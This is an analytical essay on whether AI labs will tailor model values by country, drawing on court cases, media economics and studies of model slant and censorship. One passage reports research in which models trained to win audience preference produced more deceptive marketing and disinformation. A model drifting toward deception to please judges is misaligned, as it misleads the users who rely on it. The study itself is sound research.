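Hiding content by country works only if courts accept it, and Canada's Supreme Court did not in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Datalink, a distributor of Equustek's networking equipment, had sold the equipment as its own and then used Equustek's trade secrets to build a competing product. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results, but only on its Canadian site. The court ordered Google to remove Datalink's sites from results worldwide, reasoning that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada and a local order would achieve little.

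The judges added that Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law. A California court then declared the order unenforceable in the United States. A Canadian judge still refused to lift it, because American law did not prevent Google from removing the sites voluntarily.

The EU's highest court decided two cases about this in the autumn of 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French privacy regulator wanted Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people have certain results removed from searches for their name. The court held that EU law requires Google to remove results only from its EU versions, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from using other versions. But EU law doesn't forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

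Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, the court considered a post that called an Austrian politician a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". Austrian courts had found the post unlawful. The EU court held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts that are identical or carry essentially the same message. It also held that EU law doesn't prevent such an order from applying worldwide, within the limits set by international law.

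An order usually covers the country or region whose law the content breaks. A court is more likely to make it worldwide when it has power over the company, a local order would be useless, and most other countries would also object to the content. A worldwide order is therefore easier to justify for trade-secret theft than for blasphemy. In May 2024, an Australian judge refused to extend a worldwide order against X over a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X had already hidden the video in Australia. Demands for worldwide restrictions remain uncommon, and Meta's *Global restrictions* commits the company to using every available appeal against them.

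These cases suggest that a court might order an AI lab to stop its model worldwide from repeating a false accusation about a named person. A worldwide order to draw India's official borders would be much harder to defend, because complying would break Chinese law.

### The same rules in different languages

A platform can publish one set of rules and still enforce it much better for some users than for others. In 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents showing that the company had devoted 87% of its global budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere. According to another document, Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong an estimated 77% of the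 time when they deleted posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act now makes large platforms report how many moderators they have for each official language. X's first report, in late 2023, listed 2,294 people who could work in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, two in Italian and one in Polish. Moderators can use translation software, and much of the work involves images, but two Italian speakers still can't cover as much as 52 French speakers.

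Language models may narrow this gap, because one model can review posts in many languages. Meta reported in 2025 that language models were starting to outperform people on some of its policies, and by March 2026 it was deploying more advanced AI systems for enforcement. People who read each language still have to check for the model's mistakes. A lab selling a global model needs such people too. If it tests refusals thoroughly in English but barely in Amharic, Ethiopian users will in effect get an unplanned local version.

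### One announcement with two speeds

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hateful conduct policy worldwide, for instance by allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. It also announced that it would replace fact-checking by outside organisations with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. That change would apply at first only in the United States.

When Brazil's government demanded an explanation, Meta confirmed that the new hateful-conduct policy already applied there and that fact-checking would end only in the United States for the time being. A company can rewrite a policy once for everyone, but fact-checking involved contracts with organisations in many countries, and regulators in places such as the EU expected platforms to act against disinformation. More than a year later, Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews its content decisions,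 was still preparing advice on expanding Community Notes abroad.

Mark Zuckerberg explained the changes by calling the recent American elections a "cultural tipping point". The American vote thus helped change what people in Brazil could say about one another, even though Brazilian law and opinion had not changed. Users of a global model face the same risk whenever politics changes in the lab's home country.

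### How far a model resembles a platform

When Twitter hid a post, it could put a notice in its place and count it in a report, because the post already existed with an author, an address and fixed wording. A model writes each answer from scratch, and when a restriction changes an answer, nothing marks what the model would otherwise have written.

This makes an omission hard even to define. If a model gives a three-paragraph history of a country and doesn't mention a massacre, it may be following a local instruction or keeping the answer short. The EU court's idea of "equivalent" posts is also hard to define for a model. The court wanted orders specific enough that a platform could find equivalents without judging each one afresh, but a model can express the same accusation in thousands of ways, or imply it without stating it.

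Detecting an omission in a model's answers also takes statistics. Anyone in Ankara can check whether a post is visible there by opening it. But if a global model mentions the massacre in 90% of its answers and a local version does so in 80%, a researcher would need about 200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Collecting them costs very little for one question, but the researcher must first suspect that the two versions answer that question differently.

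On a social platform, the author is the person most likely to notice censorship. Kumar Nayan went to court over his account, and İmamoğlu's followers could see that his account was gone. When a model leaves out a dissident's argument, the dissident loses no post and gets no notice, and users who have never heard the argument won't notice that it's missing.

A lab can restore some of this by separating the answer from the restriction. The global model could write its usual answer, and a filter could then remove whatever local law bans and mark the gap. The lab would have a record of what it removed, so it could fairly easily keep OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions. Disclosure is hardest if the lab trains the model not to produce the content at all, because it would then have to guess what was missing or generate a second answer for comparison.

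The other large difference is that a platform mostly carries other people's opinions, while a model's answer comes from the company itself. Facebook can hide a Vietnamese activist's post without endorsing the government, but a chatbot asked about the activist has to generate its own wording. Courts may also attribute a chatbot's answers to the company. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded, and treated the claim as xAI's own statement. A lab can therefore less easily than a platform blame its users when something offends a government, or justify itself to its other customers when it gives in.

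Even so, much of the platforms' experience should carry over to labs. Governments will send more requests once companies can easily comply, and a filter makes compliance easy for a lab too. A government's ability to slow or block a service matters more than the exact wording of its law. Labs can also publish the demands they receive, as Meta did with Vietnam's demand about Threads, because written demands from ministries are still easy to count.

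The Chinese cases apply to AI models with some adjustment. Google and LinkedIn each ran a censored service under their own name, were criticized for it in the United States, and eventually ended it. Apple is instead letting a Chinese partner's model answer many of the questions. If those answers offend Americans, Apple can at least say that another company's model wrote them.

The platforms' confidence that a local restriction leaves other content unchanged is the part of their experience that applies least to AI models. Hiding one post in Turkey doesn't alter the next post a Turkish user reads, but telling a model not to criticise a president could also make it less likely to criticise his ministers, his budget and his party's history.

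## What users reward and what competition does with it

Governments can order a lab to change its answers, but a lab will also change its model if enough users switch to another chatbot or stop paying. For almost a century, economists have studied how sellers respond to customers with different tastes, first with shops and later with newspapers, and much of that work applies to chatbots.

### Two sellers on a line

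In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) pictured customers living along a street where two sellers choose their locations. The street can also stand for political opinion. Suppose 100 million users hold views spread evenly from 0, the far left, to 100, the far right. Two labs each offer one free chatbot, and each user picks the one closer to her own views.

If the labs start at 25 and 75, they get 50 million users each. The first lab can then move to 65 and win everyone up to 70, halfway between the two. The second can respond by moving to 64 and win everyone below 64.5. The labs stop moving only when both are at 50, where neither can gain users by moving. Users are then 25 points away from the nearest chatbot on average, compared with 12.5 at the start.

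Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and he thought they would still move towards the centre. Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) found a mistake in his argument. When two sellers stand close together, either can take the other's whole market with a small price cut, so no pair of prices is stable. The paper then assumed that a buyer's loss from a poor match grows with the square of the distance to the seller. Under that assumption, stable prices exist wherever the sellers stand, and both sellers do best by moving as far apart as they can.

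The table applies their formulas to the two labs. A user the full length of the line away from a chatbot loses $20 worth of satisfaction by using it, and a user half that distance away loses $5.

| Positions | Prices above cost | Users (millions) | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $0 and $0 | 50 and 50 | nothing |
| 25 and 75 | $10 and $10 | 50 and 50 | $500 million each |
| 0 and 75 | $13.75 and $16.25 | 46 and 54 | $630 million and $880 million |
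| 0 and 100 | $20 and $20 | 50 and 50 | $1 billion each |

When the first lab moves from 25 to 0, it loses 4 million users but earns $130 million more, because the two products are now less alike, which lets both labs charge more.

Free chatbots look like the fixed-price case, since their price is always zero, so labs that compete for free users should move towards the middle. Ads complicate this a little, because a lab can compete by showing fewer of them, which is like cutting a price. Labs do compete on price for subscriptions and sales to businesses, which gives them a reason to differ.

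Competing models don't have to differ in politics, though. In a 1998 paper, *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, Andreas Irmen and Jacques-François Thisse showed that when products vary in several ways and one characteristic matters enough to buyers, two firms move as far apart as possible on that one and stay close together on all the others. So labs whose customers care mostly about coding skill or price could build quite different products with nearly the same politics.

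### What newspapers did

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to the press in *The Market for News* (2005). They assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. When readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition lowers prices without reducing the slant. When readers disagree, a single newspaper that wanted to sell to everyone would stay near the middle, but two competing newspapers take opposite sides. They may slant further than even their most extreme readers' beliefs, because being more different lets both charge more. A reader who bought both could piece together a balanced account.

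For chatbots, this implies that domestic and foreign labs would slant their answers the same way on questions where a country's people agree. Nearly all Indians who ask where their border with China runs probably expect the Indian answer, so every lab competing for them has a reason to give it. On questions that divide a country, the theory predicts different models for rival camps instead of one national model.

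In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested how closely newspapers follow their readers' politics. They found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other, such as the Republicans' "death tax" for the estate tax, and counted them in more than 400 American dailies. Newspapers sold better among readers who shared their slant, and owners responded to that demand. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers, while who owned the paper explained far less.

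A newspaper chain with one paper in a liberal city and another in a conservative one was, in effect, selling local versions. Making them different added almost no cost, because each paper already had its own reporters and editors. An AI lab starts with one model and has to pay to make each different version. The lab also risks more than the chain did if people compare versions, since readers in Dallas never expected their paper to match San Francisco's.

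Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* cites research by Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, who described early American newspapers as little more than publicity funded by politicians. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics still advertised their connection to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, papers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology. A chatbot that a ministry pays for is more like the early papers, because its users are not the customer.

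### One firm with many versions

In these theories each firm usually sells one product, but a lab can offer several versions of its model. Most of the improvement in fit comes from adding a second version. In the example above, a single version at 50 costs the average user $1.67 in poor fit. Two versions, at 25 and 75, reduce that to 42 cents, three to 19 cents, and four to 10 cents.

With 100 million users, the second version is therefore worth up to $125 million a year, the third up to $23 million and the fourth up to $8 million. A tuned version costs $12 million a year in the earlier worked example, so a lab without rivals would stop at three versions. If it used system prompts at $0.2 million each, it would make 12, provided the prompts worked as well as tuning and cost nothing to run.

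Those versions would suit political camps rather than countries, and the lab would still have to let users choose among them. National versions add little when people disagree mostly within countries, as an earlier section showed.

A lab might also make extra versions to keep rivals out. Richard Schmalensee argued in 1978 that the big American cereal makers had done this by filling every gap in the market with another brand, which left newcomers no profitable place to enter. Kenneth Judd replied in 1985 that extra brands don't always deter entry. If a newcomer enters anyway, the price war over one brand also lowers the prices of the established firm's similar brands, so the firm may prefer to withdraw the brand under attack. A local version that consists of a system prompt is very easy to withdraw, so it should do little to discourage a local company from building its own model. A version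 that took two years and a ministry's cooperation to build might discourage it more.

*Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) describes another way to keep a rival out. In it, firms sell prediction models to one customer, who can buy several and average them. A model's *bias* is the error it makes consistently, and its *variance* is the error that comes from chance variation in its data. Averaging two models cancels some of the variance, but it can't remove the bias if both are biased in the same direction.

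An established firm can exploit this by choosing a model with more bias and less variance. In the invented example below, each point of error costs the customer $1, and a rival that can build either model is deciding whether to pay $1.80 to enter the market.

| Established firm's model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Most a rival's model could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 1 | 4 | 5 | $2.00 |
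| More biased | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | $1.65 |

If the firm sells the more accurate model, the rival enters and each of them can charge $2. The customer pays for both and averages their predictions, which leaves an error of 3. Counting each unit of error as $1, her total cost is $7. If the firm sells the more biased model, the rival stays out and the firm can charge her $4.80, assuming her own guess would have an error of 10. Her total cost is then $10, the same as if she had bought nothing.

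The result shows that a firm can profit from a worse product if that product leaves a rival less to add. It doesn't show that labs will slant their models politically to keep competitors away, because bias in this sense has nothing to do with politics. The paper also considers only one customer, while national versions depend on a market with different kinds of buyers. Dasaratha and colleagues leave such markets to future work, though they expect firms in them to aim different models at different buyers.

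### When being different pays

Users of AI tools also compete with each other, which can reward variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) builds on evidence that people who use these tools produce more similar work. This hurts advertisers and novelists, who earn less when someone else has had the same idea.

Suppose two writers use the same tool to choose between two topics, one worth 3 and the other worth 2. If they choose the same one, they split its value. They can't coordinate, but each can decide how often to follow the tool's first suggestion.

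| How often each writer picks the better topic | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Always | 3.0 |
| 80% of the time (what competition produces) | 3.6 |
| 60% of the time (best for both together) | 3.8 |

Competition makes the writers more varied, but less so than would be best for everyone. A writer who picks the more valuable topic gains partly by taking half of its value from the other writer, and she ignores that loss. Raghavan proves that, in his model generally, more competitors or heavier penalties for overlap increase variety, but never beyond what would be best for everyone. Competition still produces at least half of the best possible total value.

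He then had six small open-weight models play Scattergories, a game in which players answer prompts such as "a fish beginning with S" and do worse if somebody else gives the same answer. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better, because it could produce many different valid answers while Llama mostly had one good one. A tool that scores lower on a benchmark can therefore win users by giving answers that the popular tools don't.

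This is encouraging for a developer in Jakarta or Riyadh whose model can't match the best American ones. An advertising agency there might use it for ideas that its competitors' chatbots wouldn't suggest. But the argument depends on users losing something when others get the same answer. A student asking about the causes of a war doesn't mind if other students read the same explanation, and a patient would probably be reassured to hear that others got the same answer. The effect Raghavan describes should produce more variety in slogans and short stories than in answers about history.

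### Training a model to win an audience

A lab can also let its audience shape the model directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this affects honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each time, 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini picked which of two messages they preferred.

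The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the characters had chosen. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the characters would say about each message. They used rank-16 adapters, the typical size described earlier. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are some of the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won against its untrained self | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
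|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception is the last row, where Llama won more often and made fewer false claims. The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

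The audience was mostly simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Even this modest advantage would be useful to a seller with millions of customers.

A local version trained on local judges' preferences would learn in much the same way. If judges there slightly prefer a heroic account of a war, the model will learn to provide one, even if nobody at the lab decided that it should flatter the country. El and Zou didn't test national opinions, though, and a careful lab would check for such flattery.

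### How Americans rate slanted answers

The largest study of whether audiences would reward such flattery suggests that people may prefer fairness. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as whether to keep the death penalty. They removed the models' names and asked Americans to compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people.

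Respondents from both parties saw most of the models as leaning towards the Democrats. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that both groups saw nearly all the models this way on 18 of the 30 questions. In the results published in May 2025, OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the most neutral, but by late summer, when the researchers tested newer models, Grok scored furthest left.

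Grok's score suggests that an owner's politics may matter as little for AI models as Gentzkow and Shapiro found they did for newspapers. But the reason must be different, because the newspapers matched their slant to their readers. If labs had done the same with American users, their models would have settled near the middle of American opinion, as in Hotelling's fixed-price case. Instead, the models clustered to the left of it. Their shared slant more likely comes from similar training text and methods than from what users wanted.

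Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. Partisans rated answers that leaned their way higher than other people did, but this effect was smaller. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents reported more satisfaction. Republicans were also modestly more interested in using the models again.

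For a lab, this is evidence for one fair model over a separate one for each camp. The evidence is weaker than the number of judgements suggests, because people have nothing at stake when they rate an answer. People who praise serious newspapers often read something else, and someone who prefers a balanced answer in a survey may likewise go back to the chatbot that agrees with her.

The ratings could also be partly circular. A person who agrees with an answer may find it both good and unslanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed in a 2006 paper that even a reader who wants only the truth can end up rewarding slant. If she can't check a report, the best clue to its quality is whether it fits what she already believes. The problem shrinks when she later learns what happened. A programmer soon finds out if a chatbot's code doesn't run, but a user who asks who started a war a century ago never gets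 such a correction.

All the respondents were American, so the study can't show what counts as neutral elsewhere. An answer on gun ownership that seems balanced in Ohio might strike most people in Japan as extreme. If so, a lab that wanted people in every country to see its model as fair would need different answers for different countries, even if users everywhere wanted neutral answers.

### Do people outside America want local values?

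The choices people outside the United States make between AI models rarely show how much values affected the decision. ChatGPT leads in South Korea, for example, but that may only be because it is the most capable chatbot people there can use for free.

Gordon (2026) reports in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that demand for national AI has grown, but the reasons he gives are control and access. In June 2026 American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Days later the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a model that governments can run on their own computers, and said that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI at any moment. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Gordon that countries such as Singapore and India face growing uncertainty about American policy. A government that buys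 GLM-5.2 for this reason has to either accept a Chinese model's values or work to change them.

Pop music offers better evidence that people will pay for something local when the foreign alternative is just as good. *Pop Internationalism* (2013), by Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel, covers music charts from 22 countries going back to 1960. Listeners strongly favoured music from their own country, and the preference had grown in the most recent decade, even as the internet made foreign songs easier to find. Radio quotas for local music may explain part of the growth. Language accounts for some of the preference, but a chatbot can answer in Korean without adopting Korean values. People also choose a song for how it makes them feel, while most of what they ask a chatbot to do is practical.

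A lab could settle the question for its own product with a fairly small trial. Suppose 5% of its users in a country pay for a subscription, and it wants to know whether a local version would raise that to 5.2%, the 4% gain from local taste assumed in the earlier worked example. It would need to give the local version to about 190,000 randomly chosen users and compare them with as many users of the global model. In a country with 50 million users, the two groups together would be less than 1% of the total. The lab would have to run the trial long enough to see whether people stayed, and a journalist might well find out about it.

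### What businesses buy

American companies' use of Chinese models is a partial test of whether business buyers care about a model's values. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that startups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The article describes an investigation by two US House committees, whose chairmen consider the trend dangerous and had no reason to make the models sound attractive.

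AI models differ greatly in price. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Gordon. A company that generated 10 billion tokens a year would pay $500,000 for Fable and $8,700 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* says few executives want to pay several times more for a model because it comes from California instead of Hangzhou.

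In one week that July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. This figure overstates their share of the whole market because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also measures tokens rather than spending. If the Chinese models cost an average of $4 per million tokens and the others $20, the Chinese models would account for only 21% of the spending.

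More importantly, most of this work hardly involves values. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Guests seeking refunds are unlikely to ask about political topics such as Taiwan, and if one does, Airbnb can retrain the model or tell it to discuss only bookings. These companies have shown that they won't pay extra for American values in a task where values rarely matter, but a newspaper or a school choosing a chatbot might decide differently.

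Customers also can't reward or punish values they don't know about. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a company that adopts a model also takes in its developers' priorities and assumptions. If that causes harm, much of it will fall on others, so the company has little reason to pay to avoid it. The committee therefore wants the government to bar Chinese models from federal work and support American open-weight ones. Buyers will keep choosing on price and capability, so the support is meant to give them an American model that can compete on both.

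### When demand unites models and when it divides them

The theories disagree mainly because they assume different users. Which prediction fits depends on the kind of question and on who is paying:

| | Favours similar values everywhere | Favours different values |
|---|---|---|
| What users want | fair or useful answers | answers that confirm their beliefs |
| Where opinions differ | little, or within countries more than between them | mostly between countries |
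| How labs compete | for free users, or on capability and price | on values, with prices that respond |
| Whether users can check the answer | soon and easily | rarely or never |
| What happens when others get the same answer | nothing | the answer loses value |

When opinions differ mostly within countries, as in the second row, labs gain little from national versions. But they may still offer different models to different camps or fit the model to each user, which the audit of AI pandering found chatbots already do.

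Most of the work that businesses pay for belongs in the left-hand column. Customers in Brazil and Norway, for example, both want code that runs. A lab that competes mainly for this work has little commercial reason to change its model's values from country to country.

The right-hand column describes a much smaller set of questions, such as where a border runs or whether a national hero committed crimes. Most people in a country may agree on the answer, people across the border may hold the opposite view, and hardly anyone can check. A lab that followed only its users would face the most pressure to localise on these questions. But people ask them far less often than they ask for help with an email, and few would cancel a subscription over one answer. The revenue at stake could justify a short prompt that changes the wording on a handful of subjects long before it justified training a separate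 model.

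## How alike models' values are now

Theory gives AI labs reasons to make their models alike and reasons to make them different, so it is worth checking how existing models answer. Discussions of the evidence often mix up four comparisons:

| Comparison | Example | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Between labs | ChatGPT and Grok, both asked in English | the labs made different choices |
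| Between countries of origin | DeepSeek and Claude | the developer's law, culture or training text matters |
| Between languages | ChatGPT asked in English and in Arabic | the model's values depend on the language |
| Between countries where one product is sold | ChatGPT asked in English in Dubai and in London | somebody has localised the product |

Only comparing a model across the countries where it is sold can directly reveal a local version. Researchers have put far more work into the other three kinds of comparison, which they can run from one office.

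### How researchers measure values

Researchers usually start with the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981. They put its questions to a model and place the model on a map alongside countries. One axis runs from traditional, religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

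Survey questions make it easy to compare a model with people, but users rarely ask a chatbot questions like how they would rate abortion from 1 to 10. Researchers can instead score a model's answers to ordinary questions, but they often use another model to do the scoring, and it may have its own slant. Counting refusals takes less judgement but misses answers that leave things out. Human ratings show what users notice, as in the American study that found a preference for unslanted answers, but Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that surveys of that size are too expensive to run regularly. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* has a model choose between two people, companies or countries thousands of times, then ranks them based on its choices.

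Small differences in wording can change the results substantially. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions in 30 wordings, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but barely moved Qwen2.5-3B. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common rating in only 4 of 29 wordings.

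Nguyen and Ahmad compared this noise with the differences between models:

NSR = (σseed + σprompt) / σculture

Here σseed is how much a model's answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, σprompt is how much it varies with the wording, and σculture is how much the models' average answers differ. If a model's ratings vary by 0.2 points between repeats and 0.7 between wordings, while the models differ by 0.6, the noise-to-signal ratio is (0.2 + 0.7) / 0.6 = 1.5. When the ratio is above 1, a single answer is weak evidence of how that model differs from the rest. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question.

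The ratio can be high even when the test works. If the models really agree on a question, σculture will be small and the ratio will be high, however carefully the researchers phrase the question. With neutral wording, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was in the self-expression half of the map despite the noise, so claims about which half a model is in are much safer than claims about which country it resembles.

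### Different labs, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues present the best-known evidence that models are alike in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. To measure similarity, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

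In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request are bound to look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. But nobody had checked how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

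In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from models and people, using 23 open-weight models and 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from two different models scored 0.750 for similarity, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. The models also wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues showed that length didn't explain why a single model repeats itself, but they didn't report the same check for similarity between different models.

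A simpler test avoids the problem by asking for one word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1, to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked for any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Models from Chinese labs were about as conformist as those from the leading American labs.

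*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted sentences in web pages for their own purposes. Both authors work for Glasp, a highlighting company. After allowing for the position and length of the sentences, two models typically agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Models from different countries agreed as much as models from the same country. Two models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as two from 2024.

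All of this measures habits of writing and choosing. Two models can both say "oak" and still disagree about Taiwan.

### Models' values and people's

In a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among several answers that expressed different values. A grieving user, for example, might get an answer that draws on faith or a secular one.

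People within each country varied widely, which supports the case for fitting models to individuals. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both axes. That figure measures how much of the human range the models covered, not how many people liked the answers. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

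*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models in 2026. The investor Tunguz points out that most landed in the self-expression half of the survey's map but were surprisingly far apart within it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together, so models from different countries can give similar answers. The distances on the map deserve some caution because tone can move a model a long way.

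The Center for AI Safety's forced-choice tests suggest even more agreement. According to Parikh, models on the center's dashboard rank the world nearly identically. The dashboard includes American models such as Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3, as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Left and right

Three tests from 2026 looked for political slant in chatbots. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to leading models, and The Decoder reported the results. In the Financial Times's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested which way chatbots nudge their users; Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* gives the details by model. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle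 with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

| Test | Grok | OpenAI's models | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post (Schaul) | left more often than not | furthest left | both sides in 93% of cases | strongly left |
| Financial Times (Burn-Murdoch) | centre-right | centre-left | centre-left | centre-left |
| Forum AI (The Star) | right, when biased | left, when biased | left, when biased | not tested |

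The tests give different results for Grok, which American raters in 2025 had also placed on the left. The results may all be correct, because each test measured something different. The Post measured which side a model's answers favour, the Financial Times which way the model pushes users, and Forum AI the bias in answers about news. Grok has also changed between versions.

DeepSeek's results are more useful for comparing countries. On questions that divide American voters, DeepSeek's model leans about the same way as OpenAI's, and the Chinese government has little reason to care about the answers.

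### Where the developer's country shows

The differences are much clearer on questions that do matter to the developer's government. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. A typical prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable the description was, from very negative to very positive. Asking for a description resembles ordinary use more than a survey does, although each model graded its own work.

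Buyl and colleagues found that Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Russian models gave higher ratings to people who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union. The largest gaps between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English mostly concerned Hong Kong opposition politicians and human rights activists, whom the American models rated higher, and communist leaders, whom the Chinese models rated higher. But American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at users abroad. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact positions are out of date.

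The developer's country has an even stronger effect on refusals. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

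Chinese training text contains less about censored subjects, which could explain some of the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and foreign models. But asking in English instead of Chinese changed the rates much less than switching between Chinese and foreign models did, and the gap was far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM tested came out before China's rules took effect, which may explain its lower refusal rate, but so may its academic origins. Pan and Xu think government regulation is probably an important cause but stress that their comparison can't prove it.

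*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of Chinese models, suggests that counting only refusals understates the difference. It also counted deflections, such as sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily, which made up 23% of political answers in Chinese but 2% in English. China's standard effectively requires models to answer without embarrassing the government, so the government would presumably prefer a deflection to a refusal.

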